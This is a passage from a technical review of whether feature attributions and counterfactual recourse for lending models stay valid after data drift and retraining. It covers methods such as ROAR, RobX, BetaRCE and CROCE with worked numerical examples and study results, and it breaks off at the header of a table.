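This is good evidence that the features that mattered most to the model overall stayed the same, but it is weak evidence about individual borrowers. Tiwari saved the SHAP explainer with the model and reloaded it for the tests, so the same application would presumably have received the same explanation in both years. Only a different mix of applicants could have changed the ranking. Even with refreshed background data, a global ranking can hide reversals in individual attributions. If everyone's income rises by £10,000, the average absolute attribution to income stays the same,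 but the attribution for an income of £35,000 goes from $+5w$ to $-5w$.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* trained an Isolation Forest on the earliest 60 percent of 590,540 online card transactions and applied it, without retraining, to the rest, split into four later windows. In each window, between 54 and 70 percent of the 376 features had shifted significantly, but statistical tests found no change in how the features related to fraud. The explanations come from ExIFFI, which is not model-agnostic because it uses the paths that a transaction takes through the forest's trees. The results may therefore not carry over to LIME or SHAP.

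To test an explanation, the study replaces a transaction's five most important features with their medians from the training period and measures how far the anomaly score moves. For the unchanged forest, the score moved by an average of 3.49 percent in the first window and 3.17 percent in the last, a relative decline of 9 percent. The author interprets this as a loss of fidelity. But the top five features' share of total importance also fell slightly, from 18 to 17 percent. Replacing them would therefore move the score less even if the explanation were as accurate as before, which could account for part of the decline.

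### Advice that takes time to follow

Under a fixed model, a counterfactual is guaranteed to stay valid only for someone who reaches the exact point it describes. People usually receive advice about one or two features, and the others keep changing while they act on it. Suppose the lender requires an income of 40 in constant prices. An applicant with an income of 35 is told to raise it by 5 and takes two years to earn the raise, while inflation reduces the income's real value by 1 each year. The applicant returns with a real income of 38, and the same model rejects the application.

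In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with a classifier that never changes. They treated advice as an amount to add to certain features after a delay, during which each feature follows its own trend and fluctuates randomly. Their more realistic tests started from the Adult income data, the COMPAS criminal records and a set of loan applications. None of these datasets follows people who reapply, so the team added growing and seasonal trends and simulated 2,000 people over 100 time steps.

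The study compared a time-aware method with several "robust" ones, which look for advice that would still work if the applicant's details differed slightly from those on record. The table gives the share of each method's advice that worked on the loan data at different times. For the robust methods, the figures are for the larger of two safety margins.

| Method | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 70 | Step 100 |
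|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, treats features as independent | 91% | 54% | 57% | 17% |
| Robust, causal, for the individual | 92% | 65% | 66% | 24% |
| Robust, causal, for similar people | 78% | 60% | 61% | 39% |
| Time-aware, causal, for similar people | 82% | 89% | 84% | 72% |

Applicants in the loan data could change their income or savings, but only income followed a trend. The time-aware method forecast this trend and included income in its advice. The robust methods left income out and failed when income drifted. The forecasts were not always reliable, and the 72 percent figure has a standard deviation of 41 percentage points over ten runs.

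On the Adult data, trends lowered success rates much less. One robust method succeeded in 97 percent of cases at step 100, slightly more than the time-aware method's 96 percent. On COMPAS, the success rate of the robust method that ignores causes fell to 64 percent at step 60, recovered to 80 percent at step 70 and dropped to 51 percent at step 100. The simulated trends had a seasonal part, so advice that fails in one month may work again in another.

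A larger safety margin can postpone failure, but De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually make the advice fail. This result is modest because the trend in the proof can be as steep as necessary. More surprisingly, advice tailored to one individual also became less reliable over time in their simulations without any trend, and the decline grew with the size of the random fluctuations in people's circumstances.

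Telling applicants to ask for new advice when they reapply doesn't solve the problem, because the new advice also takes time to follow. No one knows how often recourse fails this way in practice. Banks have records of people who reapplied but rarely publish them, according to the paper. The percentages in the table depend on trends that the team chose.

### Feature attributions after retraining

For their retraining tests, Meyer and colleagues trained neural networks with five layers of 50 units, always from the same initial weights. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the HELOC and Adult data. They shifted the World Health Organization (WHO) data by adding the years from 2012 onwards, and the networks predicted whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median.

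The table shows how often the top five features, in any order, were the same and had the same signs before and after retraining.

| Data and shift | Plain gradient | LIME | Kernel SHAP | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, later years added | 3% | 6% | 5% | 90% |
| HELOC, noise added | 1% | 7% | 9% | 90% |
| Adult, noise added | 38% | 84% | 32% | 94% |

The measure behind the figures of 5 or 6 percent is strict, since one different feature out of five counts as a complete failure. On the WHO data, an average of 59 percent of the top five features for LIME and 61 percent for SHAP stayed in the list with the same sign, so a typical explanation kept three of its five features. If each feature independently had a 60 percent chance of staying, all five would stay in 8 percent of cases, which is close to what the team found. Random lists with random signs would agree on only 14 percent of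 features.

The high scores on Adult are less impressive because, with only six features, most of the difficulty lies in matching the signs.

The temporal shift was also fairly mild. The WHO data run from 2000 to 2015, so about three quarters of the records were available to both networks. Adding the later years changed the period covered and also enlarged the training set. A lender that discards old loans and trains only on recent ones would change far more of its training data.

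SmoothGrad was by far the most stable method, but it needs the model's gradients, which the buyer of a vendor's closed product can't obtain. Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad is equivalent to a simplified LIME, so changes in the networks can't fully explain why LIME was less stable. Some of LIME's instability must come from its limited number of queries, a different neighbourhood or the standard program's binning of features.

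The team does not report running LIME or SHAP twice on an unchanged network, so the figures combine the effects of retraining with those of rerunning the explainer.

Meyer and colleagues attribute LIME's instability mostly to its number of samples. Their tests with XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, fit this view. Adding noise to the training data barely destabilised LIME's explanations and sometimes made them agree more, whereas a real effect of the shift should have grown with the added noise. But sampling noise can't account for all the disagreement between explanations. Plain gradients involve no sampling, and their top five features matched in only 3 percent of cases on the WHO data, so retraining had changed how the networks responded near each input.

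The paper's main advice is to use strong weight decay. When the team retrained on the WHO data, raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average distance between the old and new gradients from 0.295 to 0.003, about a hundredfold. The effect on explanations was much smaller:

| WHO data, retrained networks | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between gradients | 0.295 | 0.003 |
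| LIME, share of top features that kept their place and sign | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Kernel SHAP, the same measure | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| LIME, all top features and signs the same | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Kernel SHAP, the same measure | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The last four rows appear to concern the top three features. Weight decay makes a network's weights smaller, which usually makes its gradients smaller too. Suppose the old gradient is $(0.4, 0.3)$ and the new one is $(0.3, 0.4)$, a distance of 0.14. Dividing both by 100 reduces the distance to 0.0014, but the top feature still changes. To test whether weight decay makes the explanation itself more stable, an experimenter should divide the distance by the size of the gradients or compare the ranked lists.

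Weight decay improves agreement between the ranked lists but lowers test accuracy by about one percentage point. The improvement looks fairly reliable for SHAP. It is less certain for LIME, because the same network settings give a top-three agreement of 0.69 in the main paper and 0.59 in the appendix. That difference is almost as large as the improvement from weight decay.

On HELOC, lower learning rates, larger batches and fewer rounds of training all kept the gradients closer together. Fine-tuning the old WHO network moved the parameters less than half as far as retraining from scratch (1.53 compared with 3.50), but it moved the gradients about 80% as far (0.122 compared with 0.150). The distance between two sets of parameters is therefore a poor guide to the distance between explanations. Random forests had much more stable explanations than single decision trees, though limiting the depth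 of the trees gave mixed results.

### Counterfactuals after retraining

Rawal and colleagues tested whether recourse from an old model still works on a model trained on shifted data, using three kinds of shift. For the temporal shift, they trained on bail decisions from 1978 and then on decisions from 1980, with more than 8,000 records in each year. For the geographic shift, they trained on data from 129 school students in Jordan and then on data from 122 in Kuwait. For the third, they used the original and corrected versions of the German Credit data, which describe the same borrowers.

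They generated recourses with Wachter's method and with "actionable recourse", which allows only feature values that already occur in the data. Actionable recourse works directly on linear models, so for the other models they first used LIME to build a linear approximation. The table shows the invalidation rates, rounded to whole percentages. A dash means the method found no recourses to test.

| Model | Bail: Wachter | Bail: actionable | Schools: Wachter | Schools: actionable | Credit: Wachter | Credit: actionable |
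|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98 | 97 | 66 | 77 | 4 | 8 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100 | 3 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Random forest | 1 | 0 | 76 | – | 37 | 35 |
| Boosted trees | 0 | 0 | 57 | – | 24 | 8 |
| Small neural network | 91 | 19 | 50 | – | – | – |
| Large neural network | 0 | 0 | 30 | – | 0 | 0 |

The kind of shift alone doesn't determine what share of recourses an update invalidates. The update from 1978 to 1980 data invalidated 98 percent of Wachter's recourses for logistic regression but almost none for the large neural network, although both models were at least 94 percent accurate in both years. For the support vector machine on the corrected credit data, the update invalidated either 0 or 100 percent of recourses, depending on the search method. Such extremes could arise if the recourses all overshot the old boundary by nearly the same amount.

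On German Credit, the team also tested a method that accounts for causal relations between features. After the model changed, the invalidation rate for the method's advice was 0 percent for logistic regression, 12.5 percent for boosted trees and 96 percent for the random forest.

The geographic results look the most alarming, with every rate at least 30 percent, but they are based on very few people. The logistic-regression rates of 66 and 77 percent match 31 and 36 out of 47 students. In the credit data, 4 and 8 percent match 3 and 6 out of 77 applicants. Differences this small between search methods could easily be due to chance.

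Rawal and colleagues kept the type of model and its settings the same, but this doesn't establish their claim that the differences between the old and new models come entirely from the shift. Two random samples of bail decisions from 1978 would also produce two different models, and recourses that sit just past the boundary can fail after a change that small. The paper doesn't report a test of this, such as splitting the 1978 records in half, training a model on each half and checking how many recourses from one model failed on the other. If that rate had been 60 percent for logistic regression, the shift would account for much less than the 98 percent in the table. This control matters most for the school data, where a second sample of about 130 students from Jordan might have given a noticeably different boundary.

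The team's synthetic tests show that a shift in the data can invalidate recourses even when the labelling rule stays the same. They drew two features from normal distributions and labelled a case positive if the sum of the features was at least 0. In one set of tests, they moved the features' averages and kept the labelling rule, so the correct boundary did not move. Every model was more than 99 percent accurate. Recourses remained valid when the averages fell, but when the averages rose, invalidation increased with the size of the shift. A new model can follow the same rule almost perfectly and still place its boundary slightly too strictly, so that it rejects people who made only the minimum change.

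These tests involve a single model replacement, but some systems update their model continuously as new cases arrive. In Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, the models learned from 1,000 simulated records and then kept learning from another 2,000 while the correct decision boundary gradually moved. The initial counterfactuals came from RobX, a method designed to produce counterfactuals that remain valid after a limited change in the model.

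The share of counterfactuals that remained valid differed widely across the three simulated data streams. When the boundary rotated, only 29 percent were still valid at the end for logistic regression and 35 percent for an adaptive decision tree. The tree's figure has a standard deviation of 34 points over five repeats. The share was 71 to 75 percent on the second stream and at least 99 percent on the third. These rates cover only people whom the latest model still rejects, because Kostrzewa and colleagues stop tracking anyone whom the drift has moved to the approved side.

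On the third stream, all the counterfactuals for logistic regression remained valid but became somewhat less typical of approved cases. On average, 87 percent of their nearest recent neighbours belonged to the desired class, compared with 100 percent for new counterfactuals generated by RobX. Checking only validity would have missed this change. All three streams are simple simulations with few features, and the authors call the work a proof of concept.

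### When the advice itself causes the shift

Recourse can change the data used to train the next model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for software jobs. Good programmers tend to be active on GitHub, so the model gives higher scores to applicants with a lot of activity there. The company uses counterfactual explanations to advise rejected applicants to be more active, and some of them install a tool that posts trivial changes every day.

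Suppose, for example, that 100 applicants have high activity and 80 of them are qualified. The model gives each of them an 80 percent chance of being qualified and invites anyone above 50 percent. Then 200 rejected applicants, of whom 20 are qualified, raise their activity with the tool. The high-activity group now has 300 members, 100 of them qualified. When the company retrains the model, the estimate falls to 33 percent, and the model rejects the people who followed its advice, unless other features distinguish them.

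If the company had instead recommended a master's degree that teaches people to program, and 80 percent of those who completed it became qualified, the retrained model would still favour the degree. König and colleagues prove that recourse can invalidate itself when it recommends changing the effects of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, or when those effects influence which action it recommends. In their experiments, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse aimed at changing the prediction often failed after retraining. Advice aimed at making people qualified remained valid in a wide range of settings.

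This kind of shift depends on how many people follow the advice. One applicant with an automatic posting tool hardly affects the next model, but thousands of such applicants do affect it. A test that checks old recourses against a new model will miss the problem if few people had acted on those recourses when the company collected the new training data.

### Separating the shift from the retraining

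An ordinary before-and-after comparison changes the model and the background data together. To separate their effects, a lender can explain the same applicant with each combination of the two. Suppose that average income rises from 30 to 40 and that retraining raises the weight on income from 1 to 1.2. For the applicant on £35,000, the attributions to income are:

| | Old background (average 30) | New background (average 40) |
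|---|---|---|
| Old model (weight 1) | +5 | −5 |
| New model (weight 1.2) | +6 | −6 |

The attribution for income flipped from +5 to −6 because of the new background. The new model uses income in almost the same way as the old one, but a lender that looks only at the official explanations may blame it for the change. How the change is split between retraining and the new background depends on the order of the steps. Refreshing the background first changes the attribution by −10, and retraining then changes it by −1. Retraining first changes it by +1, and refreshing the background then changes it by −12. Averaging over both orders gives retraining a contribution of exactly 0, although it altered the attribution under both backgrounds. Reporting all four numbers avoids this problem.

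The difference between the rows still includes the chance effects of a new sample and a new seed, so the lender also needs control models from the old period.

The fraud study, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, also tests the unchanged forest's explanations on newer forests, each trained on all transactions up to the end of a window. Replacing the old forest's five top-ranked features changed the new forests' scores 72 to 77 percent as much as replacing the new forests' own top-ranked features. It also changed them about 14 to 16 times as much as replacing five random features, so the old explanations were still useful. The gap in effect between the old and new rankings didn't widen over the four windows, and the author describes it as a fixed disadvantage of using an old explanation.

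Drift does not easily explain why the gap stayed about the same size. New data made up 14 percent of the new forest's training data at the end of the first window and 40 percent by the end of the fourth. Randomness in training would fit this pattern better, since an Isolation Forest chooses its features and split points at random and ExIFFI's explanations depend on those choices. Training another forest on the original data with a new seed, and testing the old explanations on it, would show how much of the gap arises without drift.

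## Methods designed to keep explanations valid after an update

A lender that expects to retrain its model can try to give explanations that will still hold afterwards, but no explanation can hold after every possible update. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) prove in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* that for any ensemble of decision trees, another ensemble exists that rejects all of the first one's counterfactuals for a given dataset. Methods therefore have to assume something about the next model, and they differ mainly in what they assume.

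### Limits on how far the weights can move

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR, which looks for recourse that works even after the least favourable small change in the model's weights. It solves

$$x'' = \arg\min_{x'' \in \mathcal{A}} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell(M_\delta(x''), 1) + \lambda\, c(x, x'')$$

where $x$ is the applicant, $\mathcal{A}$ contains the changes that the applicant could actually make, and $c$ is their cost. $M_\delta$ is the model after its weights change by $\delta$, $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes, and the loss $\ell$ is small when the model approves. The program starts at the applicant's own details and finds the permitted weight change that does most damage to the current candidate. It then moves the candidate a small step to reduce the loss and cost under that altered model,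 and repeats both steps until the result settles.

In the lender's case, model A has a weight of 2 on income and 0 on savings, so the advised point $(0.1, -1)$ scores 0.2. If each weight may move by 0.1, the lowest score comes from weights of 1.9 on income and 0.1 on savings. That score is $1.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.09$, which is still an approval, so the point is certified. Model B's weights each differ from model A's by 2, and the same point scores −2 under model B.

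Raising the limit to 2 would not solve the problem, because the permitted models would then include one that has both weights at 0 and approves nobody. No advice could pass, not even $(0.1, 0.1)$, which A and B both approve. The limit lets the two weights change in any combination, but retraining on this lender's data usually lowers one weight as it raises the other.

For nonlinear models, ROAR applies the limit to the coefficients of a LIME approximation, which may be inaccurate and varies between runs. Upadhyay and colleagues report that 67 to 100 percent of ROAR's recourses remained valid after real shifts in lending and education data changed the model. They also prove an upper bound on the extra cost of robust recourse, but it is too loose to be of much use because, at 95 percent confidence, one of its terms is 1.22 times the greatest possible distance between two applicants.

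RBR instead limits how far the data distributions can shift. As Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) explain in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, the method samples points near the decision boundary, labels them with the current model, and fits one smooth distribution to the approved points and another to the rejected ones. It then considers all distributions within a set distance of these two and picks the recourse with the best worst-case odds of approval.

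Two other methods certify counterfactuals for neural networks. RNCE replaces each weight with an interval and checks that the network classifies the counterfactual as approved for every combination of values in those intervals. For a linear model, this is the calculation that gave 0.09. APΔS draws random weight changes within a limit and gives a probabilistic certificate. Kostrzewa and Zięba set it to certify, with 99.9 percent confidence, that at least 99.5 percent of the altered networks classify the counterfactual as approved. This takes about 1,380 samples if every sampled network must do so. They set the limit by making ten small trial updates and taking the largest weight change.

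Both certificates need access to the weights, so the buyer of a closed product can't obtain them. They also cover only networks with the same architecture and similar weights, which usually rules out a network trained from a new seed.

### Stable regions of the current model

Black and colleagues developed a method, Stable Neighbor Search, that follows their advice to look for confident predictions in smooth regions. In their experiments, common types of counterfactual failed on comparable networks up to 94 percent of the time. Stable Neighbor Search produced more consistent counterfactuals while keeping them close to the original inputs relative to other methods.

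The method uses only model A, so the lender can't use it to detect problems with model B. A's output changes at the same rate everywhere, so no region is smoother than another, and only raising income increases A's confidence. Following advice to raise income to 1 gives a score of 2 under A but still −2 under B.

RobX, the method of Dutta and colleagues, also starts from the current model. It was designed for tree ensembles, whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly. A counterfactual can have a high score and still sit next to a region of low scores, so RobX draws $K$ points from a normal distribution around the counterfactual and calculates

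$$R(x, M) = \text{mean of } M(x') - \text{standard deviation of } M(x')$$

where $M(x')$ is the model's approval probability at each of these points. The counterfactual passes if $R$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. If it fails, RobX finds the nearest training record that the model approves and that passes the test, then moves the counterfactual towards that record until it passes too.

Suppose the lender converts A's scores into probabilities with the logistic function and draws the points with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature. The probabilities around the advised point $(0.1, -1)$ have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so $R$ is 0.50 and the point fails a threshold of 0.59. If the nearest suitable record is at $(0.3, 0.3)$, RobX moves the point towards it and stops at about $(0.28, 0.18)$, which both A and B approve.

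RobX succeeds here because it moves the counterfactual towards a training record. Real applicants with higher incomes also have higher savings, so this raises both. The score itself ignores savings, as A does, and $(0.3, -1)$ would also have passed. If the search had started from a counterfactual with an income of 0.3, that counterfactual would have passed immediately and B would have rejected it.

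Dutta and colleagues removed a single record from the German Credit data and retrained a boosted-tree model with the same settings. Only about 73 percent of the counterfactuals from two standard search methods remained valid, compared with 84 and 92.5 percent for two methods whose counterfactuals stay closer to real records. RobX raised validity to nearly 100 percent in their tests on German Credit and HELOC. But its threshold has to be tuned for each dataset, and its score is reliable only if the model's probabilities are.

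### Models that retraining could produce

BetaRCE uses a sample of trained models instead of assumptions about the weights. The user decides which updates are plausible, such as new training samples or different settings, then draws many of them at random and trains a model for each. BetaRCE starts from an ordinary counterfactual and searches at increasing distances around it. It accepts the first candidate that, with a chosen level of confidence, is likely enough to get the desired outcome from a new model drawn in the same way.

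A common choice is 95 percent confidence that the survival rate is at least 90 percent. Approval by all 32 models in a sample meets this standard, because a candidate with a survival rate of exactly 90 percent would get it only 3.4 percent of the time. Approval by 31 of the 32 isn't enough, because the same candidate would get at least 31 approvals about 16 percent of the time.

For the lender, suppose the true outcome is $2x_1$ plus noise with variance 1, and each new model is an ordinary linear regression fitted to 632 fresh applicants. The refitted weights average 2 and 0, as in model A, but vary from sample to sample. The table compares three pieces of advice for the applicant at $(-1, -1)$.

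| Advised point | Total change | Score under A | Worst score if each weight moves by 0.1 | Refits that approve | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.1, -1)$ | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 74% | −2 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | over 99.9% | −2 |
| $(0.1, 0.1)$ | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | almost 100% | 0.2 |

The point $(0.1, -1)$ passes under the limit of 0.1 on each weight, but about a quarter of the refits reject it, so BetaRCE would almost certainly detect this. BetaRCE would accept $(1, -1)$, because ordinary resampling hardly ever changes the weights enough to reverse that approval. But a model like B would appear if the lender stopped using income altogether, and the refits provide no evidence of that. Only the last point remains valid under both A and B, and it doubles the total change from 1.1 to 2.2.

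BetaRCE must query all of its models for every candidate it considers. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) introduces CROCE, which does most of this querying in advance. CROCE trains 40 models on bootstrap samples and records the average approval probability they give each training record. A neural network called a normalizing flow then learns what records look like at each level of average approval. To advise an applicant, CROCE looks for the nearest point that is typical of records whose average approval is at least $\gamma$.

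The user can raise $\gamma$ to get advice that is more likely to stay valid after an update, without retraining anything. For a neural network on HELOC, raising $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the survival rate across 30 new bootstrap models from 92.9 to 97.7 percent, but it also increased the average change required from 2.2 to 3.2. RobX on its default setting and BetaRCE both had survival rates of about 79 percent and required smaller changes.

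The paper also describes $\gamma$ as the minimum share of models that should agree, but an average probability doesn't measure that share. An average of 0.7 could mean that all ten models give a 0.7 probability of approval and so approve the application, or that seven give a probability of 1 and three give 0, in which case three reject it. A lender that needs a particular share of models to agree should therefore count approvals. The tests also favoured CROCE somewhat, because its own 40 models and the test models all came from bootstrap sampling, although from different parts of the data.

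*Don't Explain Noise* (2022) applies a similar idea to random forests, where the randomness of training can invalidate a counterfactual. The user sets a target for the probability that a counterfactual remains valid. With forests of 400 trees, the paper's direct method met the target on every dataset except Spambase, a collection of emails. Sometimes raising the target didn't change the counterfactual, because the features involved could take only a few values.

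Bayesian methods work with a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, instead of separately trained models. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, search for counterfactuals with a high average approval probability and a low variance across this distribution. If the average is at least $1 - \delta$ before an update, they prove that the new average satisfies

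$$p_{\text{new}} \ge (1-\delta) - 2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}}$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions over weights. With $\delta = 0.05$, the counterfactual is sure to stay above 50 percent if the divergence is at most about 0.101. The bound is looser than it needs to be. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the factor of 2 can go, and the permitted divergence then rises to 0.405.

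Even the tighter bound gives a strong guarantee only for small updates, because the divergence adds up over all the weights. If a network has 1,000 independent, normally distributed weights and the mean of each moves by 0.05 standard deviations, the divergence is 1.25. The original bound is then below 0, and the tighter one guarantees a probability of only 16 percent. Duell and Fan tested updates that added 1 percent of the training data and adjusted only the last layer, at a very low learning rate. The divergence stayed below 0.0005, the bound guaranteed probabilities of at least 96.8 percent, and the actual probabilities were all above 99.7 percent.

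On five datasets, the method's counterfactuals were more realistic than those of two other Bayesian methods, and the original model gave the desired outcome for between 87 and 100 percent of them. The method requires a network that provides a distribution over its weights, so it is not model-agnostic.

### Averaging models to steady their attributions

A safety margin can't protect an attribution, because an attribution doesn't depend on staying on one side of a decision boundary. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) instead average the outputs of several neural networks and explain the average. The ensemble's SHAP attributions are the averages of the individual networks' attributions, so if the networks vary independently, the attributions from an ensemble of 20 have a twentieth of the variance of those from a single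 network.

Researchers trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, varying only the initial weights, then compared explanations between 50 ensembles that shared no networks. For gradient explanations on Give Me Some Credit, the median chance that an applicant's five most important features stayed the same, with the same signs, rose from 50 percent for single networks to 95 percent for ensembles of 20. On HELOC, it rose from 0 to about 40 percent with ensembles of 12.

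Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so Ley and colleagues also tried two shortcuts. One adds small random changes to the weights of a trained network and averages the altered copies. The other finds a path of almost constant loss between two trained networks and averages models along it. Combining the two reached 40 percent on HELOC with only two separately trained networks. The table gives results for DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks that uses their internals. Each figure is the average chance of keeping the same top five features and signs.

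| Dataset | Features | Single networks | Ordinary ensembles of four | Both shortcuts, four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 23 | 18% | 39% | 55% |
| German Credit | 70 | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| Adult | 6 | 63% | 75% | 81% |
| Default Credit | 90 | 29% | 54% | 58% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 39% | 60% | 62% |

Averaging helps on every dataset, but an applicant in the German Credit data would still get a different list almost three times out of four. The experiment also kept the training data fixed, so even an ensemble of hundreds of networks could have different explanations if trained on next year's applicants.

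Averaging also doesn't stabilize the main reason when two features matter about equally. Suppose each training run produces model A or model B with equal probability, and the lender deploys an average of 21 runs. For the applicant at $(-1, -1)$, the attributions to income and savings will both be close to −1. Which one is the main reason depends on whether A or B came up more often, so two such ensembles give different main reasons half the time, just as two single models do. A lender could avoid this by reporting income and savings together as one reason.

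An ensemble can make a stable model's predictions less stable. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) tested subbagging, which averages models trained on random subsets of the data, using a decision tree that classifies causes of death from interviews with relatives. Removing one training record changed an average of 0.2 percent of the single tree's predictions but 1.3 percent of a 500-tree ensemble's, because the random choice of subsets added noise. Under bootstrap resampling, a much larger change to the data, the ensemble reduced the share of changed predictions from 31.7 to 12.5 percent. These results concern predictions, but a lender could use the same test to check whether an ensemble steadies its attributions under the updates it expects.

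### Importance across all good models

An ensemble includes only the models that training happens to produce. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends measuring a feature's importance across the whole Rashomon set and across resampled versions of the data, since changing a single record can alter the estimate. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* shows how much the set itself can change. In one simulation with 124 records, the set contained from ten to more than 10,000 models, depending on the bootstrap sample. One feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, so some good models didn't rely on it. In another sample it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which made the feature look essential.

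The paper's method draws $B$ bootstrap samples, finds the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}_b$ for each one, and calculates the importance $\phi_j$ of feature $j$ in every model. It then averages the results into a single distribution:

$$\widehat{RID}_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f) \le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}$$

The method calculates the share of good models from each bootstrap sample in which the feature's importance is at most $k$, then averages these shares. Each sample counts equally, however many models its set contains. If a feature matters in all ten models from one sample and in half of the 10,000 from another, the average share is 75 percent. Pooling all the models would give about 50 percent, because nearly all of them come from the second sample.

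In four simulations, the intervals from a single training set contained 95 percent of the importance values the researchers calculated from the true process on new data. On noisy data, intervals from separate datasets had a median overlap of 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for two methods that use the Rashomon set without resampling. For any chosen $k$, 738 bootstrap samples are enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence.

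The researchers then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV RNA in infected cells. LINC00486, which no earlier study had linked to HIV, had an importance above 0 in 78.4 percent of good models, averaged over the bootstrap samples. Without resampling, the result would have been unclear, because the gene's range of importance included 0 in 96.2 percent of the samples. But the cells came from only two donors, and resampling cells doesn't show how much the result would change with other donors.

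This approach needs a complete list of good models, which researchers can compute only for a few types of model, such as linear models and small decision trees. There can be more than a trillion good trees with ten features and a depth of four. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, make the calculation up to 100 times faster. Their program lists trees from best to worst, so the user can stop after the first hundred or thousand. It accepts only features with two possible values, so a lender would have to turn income into yes-or-no questions such as "above £30,000?".

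Arslan and colleagues tested whether a short list of the best trees is enough by comparing its results with those from the best 10,000 trees on 29 datasets. The top five features from the best 100 trees had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 with those from the 10,000 on 26 datasets, while the single best tree reached that level on 19. The full ranking was harder to reproduce, and the best 100 trees matched it closely on only 17 datasets.

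They measured importance by leaving a feature out and finding new trees without it, which gives a different result from permutation importance when features are correlated. In the lender's case, removing income from the data would raise the best possible error by only about 8 percent, because savings can replace it, but shuffling income in model A makes the error nine times as large. Leaving income out measures whether the lender needs it at all, while permutation importance measures how heavily model A depends on it.

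### Accuracy, faithfulness and cost

An average explanation may not describe any model in use. If the lender deploys model A but averages its attributions with those of model B, it will tell the applicant that income and savings each contributed −1. This is false, because A gave income −2 and savings 0. Ley and colleagues avoid the problem by deploying the ensemble itself, so the averaged explanation is true of the model used for the decision. An average used to support a claim about the world doesn't need to match any deployed model, but the full distribution of attributions is more informative. It would show that half the models give income −2 and half give it 0, whereas the average of −1 suggests a moderate effect that neither model has.

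Making explanations more stable can also make models less accurate. As Ley and colleagues added more noise to the weights, agreement between explanations sometimes kept rising while the models' predictions got worse. They therefore chose noise levels that lowered test accuracy by no more than one percentage point. On HELOC, altering a single network 20 times raised the average agreement from about 0.62 to 0.74 with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy alone doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, so the lender should also check that changing the top-ranked features alters the deployed model's output.

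Robust counterfactuals have a similar weakness when used to explain a past decision. Raising both income and savings is more than A required, and someone who wants to understand or contest A's decision needs the smaller change. The lender can give both counterfactuals if it makes clear which explains the decision and which is advice for the future.

Whether the safer advice is worth the effort depends on how easily people can reapply. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that B will replace A. An applicant who first raises only income makes a change of 1.1, and must raise savings by another 1.1 if B rejects the new application. The average change is 1.21, compared with 2.2 for someone who raises both from the start. Raising only income first is better on average if a second rejection does little harm, but an applicant who could lose a house purchase may prefer to raise both at the start.

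The methods that rely on many models also take more computing. BetaRCE needed 32 extra models in Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, and CROCE needs 40 plus the normalizing flow. For small tabular datasets, training this many models is usually practical, and a lender can reuse them for every applicant. Explaining an ensemble is a bigger problem because every query has to run all of its networks. One set of SHAP explanations took Hwang's team about 24 hours, and an ensemble of 20 similar networks could take 20 days without parallel computing. Ley and colleagues' shortcuts reduce the computing needed for training but not for queries, since the altered copies also have to run.

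A lender could avoid most of this expense by recording its advice and honouring it, as Wachter and colleagues suggested. Dutta and colleagues object that this would require a lot of storage and could be unfair. The storage objection is weak, since a million counterfactuals of 23 features fit in less than 200 megabytes. The fairness objection is stronger, because the lender could approve one applicant and reject another with nearly identical finances on the same day, only because the first had a letter of advice from the previous year.

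## Direct comparisons of different kinds of update

Most experiments so far have tested only one kind of update, and each research group used its own data, models and search methods. Comparing their invalidation rates therefore doesn't show which kind of update invalidates the most counterfactuals. To find out, researchers have to test the same counterfactuals against several kinds of update. A few studies have done this, but they leave out feature attributions.

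### One missing record or a new seed

Black and colleagues compared two kinds of update on six datasets. Three are about loans and credit cards, and the others are about brain recordings, fetal heart monitoring and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. For each dataset, they trained one neural network and generated counterfactuals from it. They then trained 100 networks from the same starting weights, each without one randomly chosen record, and another 100 on the full data with new seeds. The table gives the invalidation rates for Wachter's method with straight-line distance, before and after Stable Neighbor Search moved the counterfactuals to smoother, more confident regions.

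| Dataset | One record removed | New seed | One record removed, stabilised | New seed, stabilised |
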